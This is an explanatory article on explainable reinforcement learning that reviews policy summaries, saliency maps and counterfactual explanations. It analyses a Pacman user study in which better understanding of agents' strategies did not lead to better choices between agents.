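# Understanding an AI Agent's Strategy and Choosing the Right Agent for a Task

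## What it means to understand an agent and to choose one

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as driving a car to an address or playing a game to the end. People who use agents often have several to choose from. Researchers in explainable AI try to make AI systems understandable to their users. They have developed ways to show how an agent behaves, partly in the hope that a person who understands the available agents will choose the right one.

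A person can understand how two agents behave and still choose the wrong one for a task. Suppose a household has two robot vacuum cleaners and half an hour before guests arrive. One robot moves slowly along the walls and goes over every strip twice. The other crosses the open floor in fast straight lines and turns away from furniture. The owner has watched both and describes them this way. She sends the fast one because it will cover more floor. But nearly all the dirt in this flat lies along the skirting boards and under the table, so the slow robot would have picked up more of it. She described both robots correctly but misjudged how well their habits would clean this flat.

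Huber, Demmler and colleagues (*GANterfactual-RL*, 2023) found the same pattern in an experiment with Pacman-playing agents. Explanations helped people understand the agents but did not improve their choices.

### Policy, strategy, reward function, outcome

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. The fast robot's policy is the computation that turns a camera image, a position and a battery level into a movement of the wheels. In the usual notation, the policy π takes a state s, the situation as the agent registers it, and returns an action π(s). There are far too many states for anyone to read such a policy in full, but a person can notice a pattern in the agent's behaviour, called its strategy, and put it into words ("keeps to the open floor").

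Most of the agents in this research are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and a training program shifts its policy towards those that earn more reward over time. The reward function is the scoring rule for that training. Suppose the manufacturer gave the fast robot one point for each new square metre it crossed. The owner would score it by how much dirt is gone when the doorbell rings. The outcome is the result an agent achieves on the user's task.

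A person can know an agent's reward function without knowing its strategy. Huber and colleagues point out that a reward function sets an agent's goals only indirectly, and that the resulting strategy may surprise people even when it is optimal for that reward. The rule of one point per square metre includes nothing about furniture, but the robot could still learn to turn away from chairs because weaving between their legs takes time.

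### Three kinds of explanation

A policy summary is a short selection of situations that shows how an agent behaves overall. The obvious alternative is to let people watch the agent at work, but Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, object that much of what they would see is dull (a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour) and that they may give up before anything important happens. Their algorithm looks for moments at which the choice of action matters a great deal. It relies on the agent's Q-values, where Q(s,a) is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and it scores the importance of a state as

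$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The gap is large at a highway exit, where a driver who misses the turn loses a lot of time, and close to zero at a city corner where the next turning would do just as well. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring moments and adds the steps around each one for context. In Amir and Amir's experiments, a summary consisted of five clips of 40 steps. The formula measures stakes by the agent's reward function, so a summary of the fast vacuum cleaner would favour moments when it risked cleaning less floor, whatever its owner cares about.

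A saliency map explains a single decision by marking the parts of the input that most influenced it, usually as a coloured overlay on the image. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe several ways to compute one. One method covers patches of the image in turn and records how much the agent's output changes. Another calculates how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. A third traces the output backwards through the layers of the neural network, dividing it among the units that contributed, down to the individual pixels. On the vacuum cleaner's camera image, the overlay might highlight a chair leg. The owner then knows that the chair leg influenced the decision to turn, but not what the robot would have done without it.

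A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently. Given a state s and another action a′, it presents a state s′ that is as similar to s as possible but in which the agent's policy π chooses a′, so that π(s′) = a′. Huber and colleagues give an example from Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats pills in a maze while ghosts give chase. The agent does not take the shortest path to a pill, and a viewer cannot tell whether it is avoiding a nearby ghost or has failed to detect the path. The counterfactual image shows the agent heading straight for the pill when the ghost is removed, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. People explain behaviour in much the same way when they say, for instance, that a warehouse robot would have gone straight to its target if no worker had been standing there.

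Saliency maps and counterfactuals are "local" explanations because each concerns one decision, while a policy summary is "global". Before local explanations can be used, the decisions worth explaining must be chosen. In both Huber studies, a variant of Amir and Amir's algorithm selected the situations, and the researchers then added saliency maps or counterfactuals to them.

### Four things a study can measure

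Researchers can test an explanation's effect on people in several ways, and a good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another.

| Measure | What the vacuum cleaner's owner would do | What settles the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | Say which way the robot will turn at this chair | The action the policy actually picks |
| Understanding task | Say what the robot's strategy or goal is | How the developers trained it and how it behaves |
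| Choice task | Pick the robot that will remove more dirt in half an hour | The measured outcomes of both robots |
| Stated trust or satisfaction | Rate the robot, or the explanation, on a scale | Nothing; the rating is her opinion |

Next-action prediction is easy to score because researchers only have to run the policy and compare its actions with the predictions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people can sometimes guess the answer and that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal. Somebody could predict every turn at every chair and still not know what the agent is trying to do.

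An understanding task tests whether participants grasp the larger pattern in an agent's behavior. In one version, researchers train an agent on each of several reward functions, and participants match the agents to their goals. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) used four goals in the game Ms. Pacman. For example, one agent earned a point for every dot it ate, another earned points for energy pills and for the ghosts that those pills turn blue and edible, and a third earned half a point for each time step it stayed alive. In another version, which Huber and colleagues used in 2021, participants describe the agent's strategy in their own words and select the game objects that matter most to that strategy.

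In a choice task, participants pick the agent they expect to achieve the better outcome for a stated goal. In the 2021 study, participants watched video summaries of two Pacman agents and chose which one they would like to play on their behalf. The researchers determined the correct answer by recording 10,000 steps of each agent's play and computing its average score. They blacked out the running score so that participants couldn't read the answer off the screen.

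People can pass a choice task without understanding much about the agents. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the agents had trained for different lengths of time, so one was plainly a better player than another, and a viewer could spot the weaker one without being able to describe either agent's strategy. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) wrote that earlier studies had mainly examined how proficient an agent looked, whereas they wanted to know whether people understood its capabilities and limitations. Neither of the two vacuum cleaners is plainly better, since each is good at something, and the right choice depends on the goal and the flat.

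Ratings of trust and satisfaction are the easiest to collect. Gyevnar and Towers accept that these ratings reveal users' preferences, but argue that researchers too often treat them as proof that an explanation works. They would rather measure whether an explanation changes what people do, though neither of their two tables of objective measures, one for debugging an agent and one for working alongside it, includes choosing between agents. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) is more critical, suggesting that explanations designed to raise trust may mislead users. Participants can also praise an explanation that some of them need help to understand. *CausalXRL* (2026) presents an agent's play in a real-time strategy game as a graph of causes and effects. Participants called the system accessible and useful, but one of the experts needed the experimenter's help to see that a loop between two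 types of unit represented a trade-off in production and not a contradiction.

### Calibrated trust, and why researchers test it with a choice

Much of this work treats the choice of an agent as evidence about trust. The idea goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines. The review defines trust as an attitude of expecting that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the result is uncertain and the person could lose something. People can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

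Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also describe two properties of trust that matter when there are several agents. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability; someone with poor resolution trusts a very good robot and a mediocre one almost equally. Functional specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions. The owner might rightly trust the fast robot with a dusty hall but not with the skirting boards.

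None of this can be observed directly, and asking people about it is unreliable. Miller (2022) argues in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* that the questionnaires used in most studies measure perceived trust, although experiments have found that people's ratings do not correspond to their actions. Miller also objects that researchers tend to count any rise in trust as a success without establishing whether the system deserved it, even though a good explanation of a poor model should lower trust.

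Miller therefore sets out what a proper test needs. Participants must do a task with measurable performance, and they must know that they could lose something by trusting wrongly. They must be able to choose whether to rely on the machine, because without that choice they can only claim to trust it, not show that they do. The researchers must also vary the machine's trustworthiness across known levels, or they cannot tell warranted trust from unwarranted trust.

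A choice between agents fits these requirements well. In the design that Miller takes from the 2021 Pacman study, participants learn about two agents of different quality, with or without an explanation. They then choose one to do a task, without first seeing what either would do in it. If the explanation helps people decide which agent to trust, those who receive it should pick the better agent more often. Participants usually risk losing only a small bonus, which was 10 cents for each correct answer in the Pacman study. Miller argues that this risk is real, though minor, and warns against applying results from such low stakes to high-stakes decisions.

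A forced choice between two agents tests whether a person's trust ranks the agents correctly for a given goal. This is narrower than calibration in Lee and See's sense, and closer to resolution and functional specificity. An owner who greatly overtrusts both robots still makes the right choice if she trusts the slow one slightly more. Miller also describes a design in which each participant sees one agent and decides whether to use it or do the task themselves. This design can expose overtrust, as when people hand over work they would have done better themselves, but the right answer then depends on each participant's own skill.

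Lee and See also insist that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability also affect whether people rely on an agent. A choice of agent is therefore indirect evidence of trust, though the choice is what ultimately matters to somebody who has to send a robot.

### From understanding to choice

Understanding an agent helps people choose one because someone who knows how it works can estimate how well it will perform. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation: how well it performs, how it works, and what purpose its designers built it for. People also reason from one kind to another. If the owner had a record of how much dirt each robot removes from her flat in half an hour, she could compare two numbers and ignore the robots' strategies. Without such a record, the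 strategies are some of the best evidence she has.

*Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) uses search-and-rescue robots to show why understanding an agent's strategy matters in practice. After an earthquake, an operator may have to choose quickly between several robots that explore a collapsed building in different ways, and knowing how each one explores should help. The paper also cautions that people find it hard to predict a system's actual behaviour from its design, because their mental models are incomplete and unstable and they have trouble "running" them. A policy summary removes part of that difficulty by showing the behaviour itself, but the viewer still has to work out where the behaviour leads.

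Between watching and choosing, then, a person goes through roughly these steps:

1. They see some of the agent's behaviour, perhaps with a saliency map or a counterfactual. The selection may leave out the very situations in which two agents differ.
2. They infer a strategy from it, such as "keeps to the open floor".
3. They work out what outcome that strategy will bring on their own task. For this they need domain expertise, that is, knowledge of the environment and of what succeeds in it; the owner has to know where the dirt is.
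4. They compare the outcomes they expect from the agents and pick one.

An understanding task ends when the person names the agent's strategy. In a choice task, the person must also decide which agent suits the job, so a wrong pick could come from an unrepresentative set of clips, a misread strategy or a false belief about where dirt collects, and researchers can't tell which from the pick alone.

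## The Pacman study in which understanding rose and choice did not

Huber and colleagues gave the same participants an understanding task and a choice task about the same three Pacman agents. This let them check whether a group that understood the agents better also chose better. The group that saw their new explanations scored twice as high on understanding as the group that saw none, but it did not choose better.

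### The earlier test with a defective agent

When the study appeared, only one other method existed for making counterfactual images for agents that take images as input. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) had introduced this method, called "counterfactual state explanations" (CSE). CSE removes whatever hints at the agent's action from a game screen, then rebuilds the screen using a different action.

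They tested it on Space Invaders, an arcade game in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens from behind barriers. They hid the ship from one agent's screens, so this agent never saw its own position. After long training it still scored almost as many points as a normal agent, and people could not tell the two apart by watching them play. Thirty participants watched a full game by each agent and said which one had a malfunction; 17 were right. The participants then went through 20 screens, each next to its counterfactual version with the differences highlighted, and ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their own ticks, they answered the original question again, and 27 were right. Sixty percent of the group could also say what the agent could not see, which none of them could do before.

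Another 30 participants saw real game frames instead. A program had picked these frames from a store of 25 million because the agent had acted differently in them, and they often differed from the original in many ways. In this group, correct answers fell from 19 to 14, which could be due to chance. Both groups saw the chart, so the chart alone cannot explain the CSE group's improvement.

Participants needed to learn very little from the explanation to spot the defective agent, though. As Huber and colleagues point out, they only had to notice that the ship stays put in the altered images while other objects change. They also didn't have to judge how well either agent would do. The defective agent scored about as well as the normal one, so picking it would have lost almost no points. Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether counterfactuals still help when no agent is defective and the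 best one depends on the goal.

### Three agents with different rewards

The researchers trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward function. Eating a blue ghost earns Pacman many points, but an ordinary ghost kills it.

| Agent | What earned reward in training | Key object |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost agent | The game's usual points, of which blue ghosts bring the most | Blue ghosts |
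| Power pill agent | Eating power pills | Power pills |
| Fear-ghosts agent | One point for every step on which no ghost killed it | Ordinary ghosts |

The blue-ghost agent later scored the most points and the fear-ghosts agent survived by far the longest, so the right choice depended on what the participant wanted.

### How the method makes a counterfactual screen

The new method, GANterfactual-RL, has to turn a screen s into a similar screen on which the agent would choose another action a′. Huber and colleagues treat this as image translation, the technique by which a program turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra and leaves the meadow alone. All the screens on which the agent moves left form one image domain, all those on which it moves right form another, and so on for the five possible actions (the fifth is to do nothing). In symbols, the domain for action $a_i$ is

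$$A_i = \{s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i\}.$$

To explain why the agent went left, the program translates the screen from the "left" domain into, say, the "right" domain. Building such a program takes four steps:

1. The trained agent plays, and the researchers record 400,000 screens with the action it chose on each. They make it act at random a fifth of the time so that the game reaches more varied situations, but they discard the screens on which it did so.
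2. They remove duplicates and even out the number of screens per action. This left 277,045 screens for the power pill agent but only 40,580 for the fear-ghosts agent.
3. They train two neural networks against each other, using an existing design called StarGAN. The generator takes a screen and a target action and produces an altered screen. The discriminator receives real and altered screens, and learns to tell them apart and to predict the agent's action on each.
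4. The finished generator turns out a counterfactual in about a hundredth of a second.

Training penalises the generator in three ways. An adversarial loss grows when the discriminator can tell the altered screen from a real one. A classification loss grows when the discriminator does not assign the altered screen to the target action. For the reconstruction loss, the generator has to translate its altered screen back to the original action, and the loss is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the result and the screen it started from:

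$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1\right].$$

Here G is the generator, and a is the action the agent originally chose. If the generator erased a pill unnecessarily, the pill would be hard to restore to the right place, so this loss discourages changes unrelated to the decision.

The third step does not use the agent. The discriminator learns to imitate the agent's choices from the labelled screens, and the generator only has to produce screens that the discriminator accepts. The method therefore needs no access to the agent's inner workings, but the discriminator can accept an altered screen that leaves the agent's action unchanged.

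To find out how often that happens, the researchers fed counterfactuals back to the agents. The images produced the intended action 59% of the time for the blue-ghost agent, 49% for the power pill agent and 46% for the fear-ghosts agent. CSE's images did so 28%, 20% and 20% of the time. With five actions to choose from, images unrelated to the target would succeed roughly 20% of the time. The check may be a little unfair to both methods because the agents normally receive the last four frames, which lets them detect movement, but the researchers had to give them four copies of one generated frame.

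The new images also changed less of the screen, leaving between 45% and 73% of the pixel values untouched, depending on the agent, compared with about a third for CSE. In one example, the fear-ghosts agent moves down, away from two ghosts, and the target action is "up". CSE deletes Pacman and the ghosts. GANterfactual-RL moves Pacman to another corner of the maze, where going up is safe. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares another pair of images from the study and finds the CSE version unconvincing because Ms. Pacman is missing, while the newer method's version shows at least part of her. The survey counts only five methods that explain agents through counterfactual states, so there is little evidence about how such images affect people.

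### Naming the key object, then picking an agent

Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each of three groups through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The control group saw game screens without explanations. The second group saw the same screens with CSE counterfactuals, and the third saw them with GANterfactual-RL counterfactuals. Everyone read a tutorial on Pacman, played the game and had to answer every question correctly in a quiz on the rules before continuing. The two counterfactual groups then had another tutorial and quiz on the explanations.

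In the understanding task, participants saw five screens for one agent at a time, with the agent's action written above each. In the counterfactual groups, a slider under each screen gradually blended the original into the altered version, and the text above also gave the action the agent would supposedly take in the altered version. Participants then ticked up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy, from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. For each of the three agents, they earned one point if they ticked the key object and no other except Pacman, which didn't affect the score because every agent relies on Pacman's position. The maximum score was therefore three.

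In the choice task, which came afterwards, participants saw the same screens and explanations again for each pair of agents, along with their own written descriptions of the agents. They chose which agent should play on their behalf to get more points, and which should play to survive longer. This made six questions, but the researchers scored only five. They left out the survival comparison between the blue-ghost and power pill agents because the two survive for almost the same time. Participants received a $5 fee, plus 10 cents for each point in the understanding task and 5 cents for each correct choice.

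After each task, participants also rated their satisfaction with the explanations from 1 to 5. The groups had 30, 28 and 23 people after exclusions. Each group's average results were as follows.

| | Control (30 people) | CSE (28) | GANterfactual-RL (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |
| Correct choices, out of 5 | 3.23 | 3.21 | 2.87 |
| Satisfaction after the understanding task | 3.77 | 3.20 | 3.17 |
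| Satisfaction after the choice task | 3.75 | 3.14 | 3.28 |

The GANterfactual-RL group understood the agents significantly better than the control group (p = 0.001) and the CSE group (p = 0.038), but it made the fewest correct choices of the three. It may have done no better than guessing, which would give 2.5 correct choices on average, because the group's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.47 to 3.27.

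### How strong the choice result is

Huber and colleagues had predicted that GANterfactual-RL would beat both other groups, and that the control group would beat the CSE group because CSE images rarely change the agent's action and might mislead people. They used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction as evidence. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the predicted direction. For the choices, the p-values were 0.536 for control against CSE, 0.852 for control against GANterfactual-RL, and 0.876 for CSE against GANterfactual-RL.

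A one-tailed p-value near 0.5 means there was hardly any difference, and one well above 0.5 means the difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. So the participants with the best explanations chose somewhat worse than the others, although the researchers had expected them to choose better. These results don't show that the explanations did harm, because tests in the opposite direction would have given p-values of roughly 0.15 and 0.12, and differences of that size occur by chance quite often.

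The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the explanations had no effect on choice. The researchers planned for 28 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, which is about three-quarters of a correct choice in the choice task. Detecting a small effect would take far larger groups. Still, the result puts some limit on how much the explanations can have helped. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the effect of GANterfactual-RL, compared with no explanation, between a loss of 0.9 correct choices and a gain of 0.2. For CSE, the range is about 0.6 either way. The data therefore leave room for a modest benefit from CSE and a very small one from GANterfactual-RL.

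The groups were also not fully comparable. The researchers excluded seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the CSE group and none from the control group, for writing nonsense, taking much less time than average or never looking at the counterfactuals. The last criterion could not exclude anyone in the control group. The GANterfactual-RL group may therefore have kept a larger share of careful participants, which would tend to raise both of its scores. This weakens the finding on understanding more than the finding on choice, because the group came last on choice despite this possible advantage. Women also made up 40% of the control group but 26% of the GANterfactual-RL group, whose members had the most positive attitude to AI.

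### How much the participants understood

Participants in the best group averaged 1.65 out of three, or 55% of the maximum. They still missed the key object for more than one of the three agents on average, and then saw their own mistaken descriptions again when choosing an agent.

Every choice involved two agents, so cases in which a participant had both right must have been fairly rare. If errors were independent, participants would have had both right about 30% of the time in the GANterfactual-RL group and 7% in the control group. Suppose that people who had both agents right always chose correctly, and that everyone else chose about as well as control participants who did not have both right. The average number of correct choices would then have risen by only about 0.4, less than the study was designed to detect. The estimate above allows for a gain of at most 0.2, so the result counts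 against the idea that understanding turned fully into better choices. It is much weaker evidence on whether understanding helped a little, or on what people would choose if they understood all three agents well.

The counterfactuals themselves may have contributed to the low scores. If the success rates from the researchers' check also held for the 15 screens in the user study, about seven of the GANterfactual-RL images and eleven or twelve of the CSE images had captions naming an action the agent would not have taken. Yet the CSE group scored higher on understanding than the control group. Huber and colleagues take this as a sign that even these counterfactuals helped, but the evidence is weak. They had predicted the opposite, and their one-tailed test gave a p-value of 0.953. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would have given about 0.09.

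The scoring rule may also have exaggerated the improvement. A participant who couldn't decide between ghosts and blue ghosts and ticked both scored nothing, while one who ticked Pacman had only one tick left and had to choose. The researchers found that how often people ticked Pacman varied across the groups in much the same way as the scores did. Counterfactual images that move Pacman around the maze could well prompt people to tick it. This could explain only part of the improvement, because a participant who always ticked Pacman and guessed one other object would average only 0.6 out of three.

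Ticking "ghosts" also doesn't show that a participant knows how the agent responds to them. A participant could earn the point for the fear-ghosts agent while believing that it chases ghosts, and would then have a poor idea of how long it survives. The task measures whether people know what an agent's strategy is mainly about, but they need to know more than that to choose between agents.

### Satisfaction

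The control group was significantly more satisfied than the CSE group after both tasks (p = 0.004 and 0.008). Huber and colleagues report no such difference for the GANterfactual-RL group, but only because they had predicted that this group would be *more* satisfied than the control group and tested only for that. Its ratings were about as low as the CSE group's, and the p-values of 0.996 and 0.967 strongly suggest that it was less satisfied than the control group, so people who understood the agents better were, if anything, less happy with what they had seen.

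The researchers suggest that interpreting the counterfactuals took extra mental effort, and some participants in both groups complained about visual flaws in the images. The three groups spent similar amounts of time on the two main tasks, although two of them had twice as many images to look at.

### The researchers' explanation

Huber and colleagues attribute the choice result to participants' lack of domain expertise. They write that people often assume a Pacman agent that survives longer will collect more points in the long run. However, an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. A participant who correctly saw that the fear-ghosts agent avoids ghosts might therefore have picked it to score points.

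This is plausible, and would also explain why the best-informed group did slightly worse. But the researchers offered the explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. They did not vary how much participants knew about the game. They asked when people had last played Pacman, but used the answers to check that the groups were similar. Everyone had also passed a quiz that included a question on what power pills do to ghosts, so any missing knowledge must have concerned how the rules play out over a whole game. The published comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the individuals who named the right objects also made the better choices.

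The data may already contain some of the evidence needed to test this explanation. Three of the five scored choices were about points and two were about survival. If people wrongly believed that surviving longer brings more points, they should have made most of their mistakes on the questions about points, and the participants who had recognised the fear-ghosts agent's caution should have done well on the questions about survival. The published average combines all five choices, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

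## From an agent's strategy to its results

Someone who has seen that an agent avoids ghosts still has to work out how many points such an agent will score.

People can recognise what an agent is trying to do without expecting it to succeed. In an experiment in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), participants watched an agent use keys to open doors on its way to one of several gems, and guessed which gem it was heading for. In some runs, the agent used up all the keys it could get while its gem was still locked away. In one of these runs, participants recognised the right gem as soon as the agent opened the first door, even though they knew the agent could no longer reach it.

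### An agent's value for a task

An agent's value for a task is its expected total reward under the task's own scoring rule. In symbols, the value of policy π for task T is

$$V_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_T(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $r_T(s_t, a_t)$ is what the task pays for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The sum runs over every step of a game, and the 𝔼 stands for the average over many games. The averaging matters because the same policy can do well in one game and badly in the next. In *Low-complexity modular policies*, a study of programs that play a Pac-Man clone, a fixed list of nine hand-written rules played 500 games. It averaged 5,670 points but scored 10,660 in its best game.

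The user sets the scoring rule, so an agent's value depends on the task. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars, where some buyers want the safest car and others would give up a little safety to arrive sooner.

A person who can't run an agent through hundreds of games has to estimate its value some other way. In Pacman, points come from only a few kinds of event. Huber and colleagues list them in their 2021 study: 10 points for an ordinary pill, 50 for a power pill, 100 for a cherry, and 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 for the blue ghosts that Pacman eats one after another. The value for scoring points is therefore

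$$V = 10\,n_{\text{pills}} + 50\,n_{\text{power pills}} + 100\,n_{\text{cherries}} + \text{points from ghosts},$$

where each n is the average number eaten per game. Knowing the strategy tells a person which of these numbers are likely to be large. How large they get depends on the game: how soon a ghost corners Pacman, how many ghosts it can catch before they turn dangerous again, and how many pills are left in the safe parts of the maze. To estimate the value, a person needs a model of the domain as well as a correct description of the strategy.

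Researchers who train such agents observe how they play as well as predicting what they will do. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes three Pacman agents trained with different weights on four kinds of reward. The agents' preferences did not follow directly from the size of each reward, so the researchers watched each agent play several full games to identify them. In the 2023 study, Huber and colleagues had each agent play 50 games to find out which scored more and which survived longer.

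### What the three Pacman agents achieved

The table gives each agent's average results over those 50 games. The last column divides average points by average steps.

| Agent | Points | Steps survived | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost agent | 2,035.6 | 708 | 287 |
| Power pill agent | 1,488 | 696 | 214 |
| Fear-ghosts agent | 944.4 | 6,490 | 15 |

The fear-ghosts agent survived about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but scored less than half as many points. Its total score equals the points from about 94 ordinary pills, or one pill every 69 steps.

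Total points are the number of steps multiplied by the points per step. Someone who believes that longer survival means more points is, in effect, assuming that the agents earn points at similar rates. The belief could still be correct if the rates differed by a fairly large amount. The fear-ghosts agent's games were so much longer that it needed only about 31 points per 100 steps, roughly a ninth of the blue-ghost agent's rate, to match that agent's total, but it earned only about half of those 31 points.

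The rates can differ so much because of the bonus for eating several ghosts in a row. A power pill followed by all four ghosts earns

$$50 + 200 + 400 + 800 + 1600 = 3050$$

points, as much as 305 ordinary pills. More than half of that comes from the fourth ghost. An agent that keeps away from ghosts gives up the most valuable events in the game, and a long life spent collecting 10-point pills may not make up for them.

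### Five choices with one false belief

Suppose a participant identifies all three strategies correctly but believes that whichever agent survives longer also scores more. She would answer the five scored questions as follows.

| Question | Better agent | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Points: blue-ghost or fear-ghosts? | Blue-ghost | Fear-ghosts (wrong) |
| Points: power pill or fear-ghosts? | Power pill | Fear-ghosts (wrong) |
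| Points: blue-ghost or power pill? | Blue-ghost | Unclear |
| Survival: blue-ghost or fear-ghosts? | Fear-ghosts | Fear-ghosts (right) |
| Survival: power pill or fear-ghosts? | Fear-ghosts | Fear-ghosts (right) |

Her belief doesn't settle the third question, because neither agent is especially cautious. If she guesses on it, she averages 2.5 correct answers overall. If she remembers that blue ghosts are worth a lot, she gets 3, and if she decides that chasing ghosts is the riskier habit, she chooses the power pill agent and gets 2. Someone who understood nothing and guessed every answer would also average 2.5, so understanding the strategies perfectly gains her at most half a correct answer.

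The group with the best explanations averaged 2.87, between 2.5 and 3. That fits the researchers' account, but a mix of people who guessed and people who knew the game well could have the same average.

### When more understanding makes choices worse

A simple model shows how the two steps combine. It is only an illustration, and none of the studies used it. A person has to choose between two agents, one of which is better for the task. Let u be the chance that she has understood the agents' strategies, and d the chance that, having understood them, she judges correctly which will do better. If she hasn't understood them, she guesses. Then

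$$P(\text{right choice}) = u\,d + (1-u)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + u\left(d - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Suppose an explanation doubles u from 0.3 to 0.6. What this does to her choices depends on d.

| Chance of judging rightly once understood (d) | Right choices at u = 0.3 | Right choices at u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 62% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 38% |

When d is above one half, better understanding leads to better choices, but choices improve less than understanding does. Even a perfect judge (d = 1) would improve only from 65% to 80% correct choices, because people who guess are already right half the time. A study therefore needs more participants to detect the effect on choice than the effect on understanding.

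At exactly one half, her choice is no better than a coin toss even after she has worked out the strategies, so explaining them cannot help her. Below one half, she has a mistaken belief about which strategy gives better results, and the explanation gives her more chances to apply it. Huber and colleagues report a misreading of this kind in pilot tests for the 2021 Pacman study. Some people thought an agent was good when its saliency maps showed attention spread over different areas, because they took this to mean that it was considering more information. In fact, the agent had not yet learned what was important.

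For the participant with the false belief about survival, d varies by question. It is 1 for the two survival questions and 0 for the two questions about points that involve the fear-ghosts agent. For the remaining question, it is between 0.5 and 1 if she tosses a coin or goes by the value of blue ghosts, so her average is 0.5 to 0.6. If many participants shared her belief, an explanation could improve their answers about survival and worsen their answers about points, and the total would hardly change.

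The model is too pessimistic about people who haven't understood the agents. Few people in the control group can have identified both agents in a pair, yet the group got 3.23 of the five choices right, or 65%. Perhaps they picked up something useful from the screens without being able to name the key objects. If people like them choose correctly with probability g, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{right choice}) = g + u\,(d - g),$$

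and understanding helps only if d is greater than g. With g near 0.65 and d between 0.5 and 0.6, better understanding would slightly reduce the number of right choices. Nobody has measured d in such a study, however.

### Agents with the same strategy and different skill

Two agents can follow the same strategy and differ widely in how well they carry it out. In the Pac-Man clone in *Low-complexity modular policies*, a perfect agent scores 13,900 points on the first level. One that always catches three ghosts instead of four after a power pill, but otherwise plays perfectly, scores only 7,500, which is below the 8,064 that human players averaged in the same experiments. Anyone would describe both agents as eating power pills and hunting the ghosts.

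Correctly naming both strategies doesn't help a person choose between these two agents. In the model above, d is one half for such a pair. She needs evidence of skill, such as how often each agent catches the fourth ghost.

Skill also matters when the strategies differ. The blue-ghost agent hunts ghosts, and eating all four in one run earns 3,050 points, including the power pill. Its average score for an entire game was about 1,000 points lower, so it usually fell well short of what its strategy could earn. It beat the power pill agent by 548 points. If it had missed one more third ghost per game, worth 800 points, it would have scored less than the power pill agent, even though its strategy would still have been the better one for scoring points. Skill may also partly explain why the fear-ghosts agent survived so long. Huber and colleagues trained it with a different learning algorithm and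 for 10 million steps, compared with 5 million for the other two.

Viewers don't always judge an agent's skill correctly from selected clips. In a study for *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, participants watched highlights of three agents at once, and in some conditions their answers did not match the agents' measured performance. The researchers thought showing the agents together might have caused this, so they also checked whether participants judged the agents' relative performance correctly. Only some ways of selecting the highlights gave a correct impression. Amitai and Amir point out that if two agents act alike in the situations both treat as most important, their summaries can look similar even though one agent is far more capable overall.

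### What an explanation adds to a decision

If an explanation is meant to help someone choose, its value can be measured by how much it improves the result of the choice. Economists and statisticians have long valued information this way. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Going without one in the rain loses 100 points, carrying one on a dry day loses 50, and the other two combinations lose nothing.

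Suppose it rains on 30% of days, being caught in the rain without an umbrella costs 100 points, and carrying one on a dry day costs 50. Always leaving the umbrella at home costs 30 points a day on average, and always taking it costs 35, so without a forecast it is best to leave it. Now suppose half of all days start cloudy, and it rains on 50% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones. Someone who takes the umbrella only when it is cloudy loses an average of 25 points on cloudy days and 10 on clear ones, or 17.5 overall. Looking at the sky is therefore worth 12.5 points a day. If clouds raised the chance of rain only to 32%, they would still give some information about rain, but looking at the sky would be worth nothing because it would still be best to leave the umbrella at home.

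Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this to explanations of AI models. They start with an ideal reasoner who knows how likely each state of the world is, updates correctly on whatever signal V she receives, and picks the best action a. Her expected payoff is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid V = v]\Big],$$

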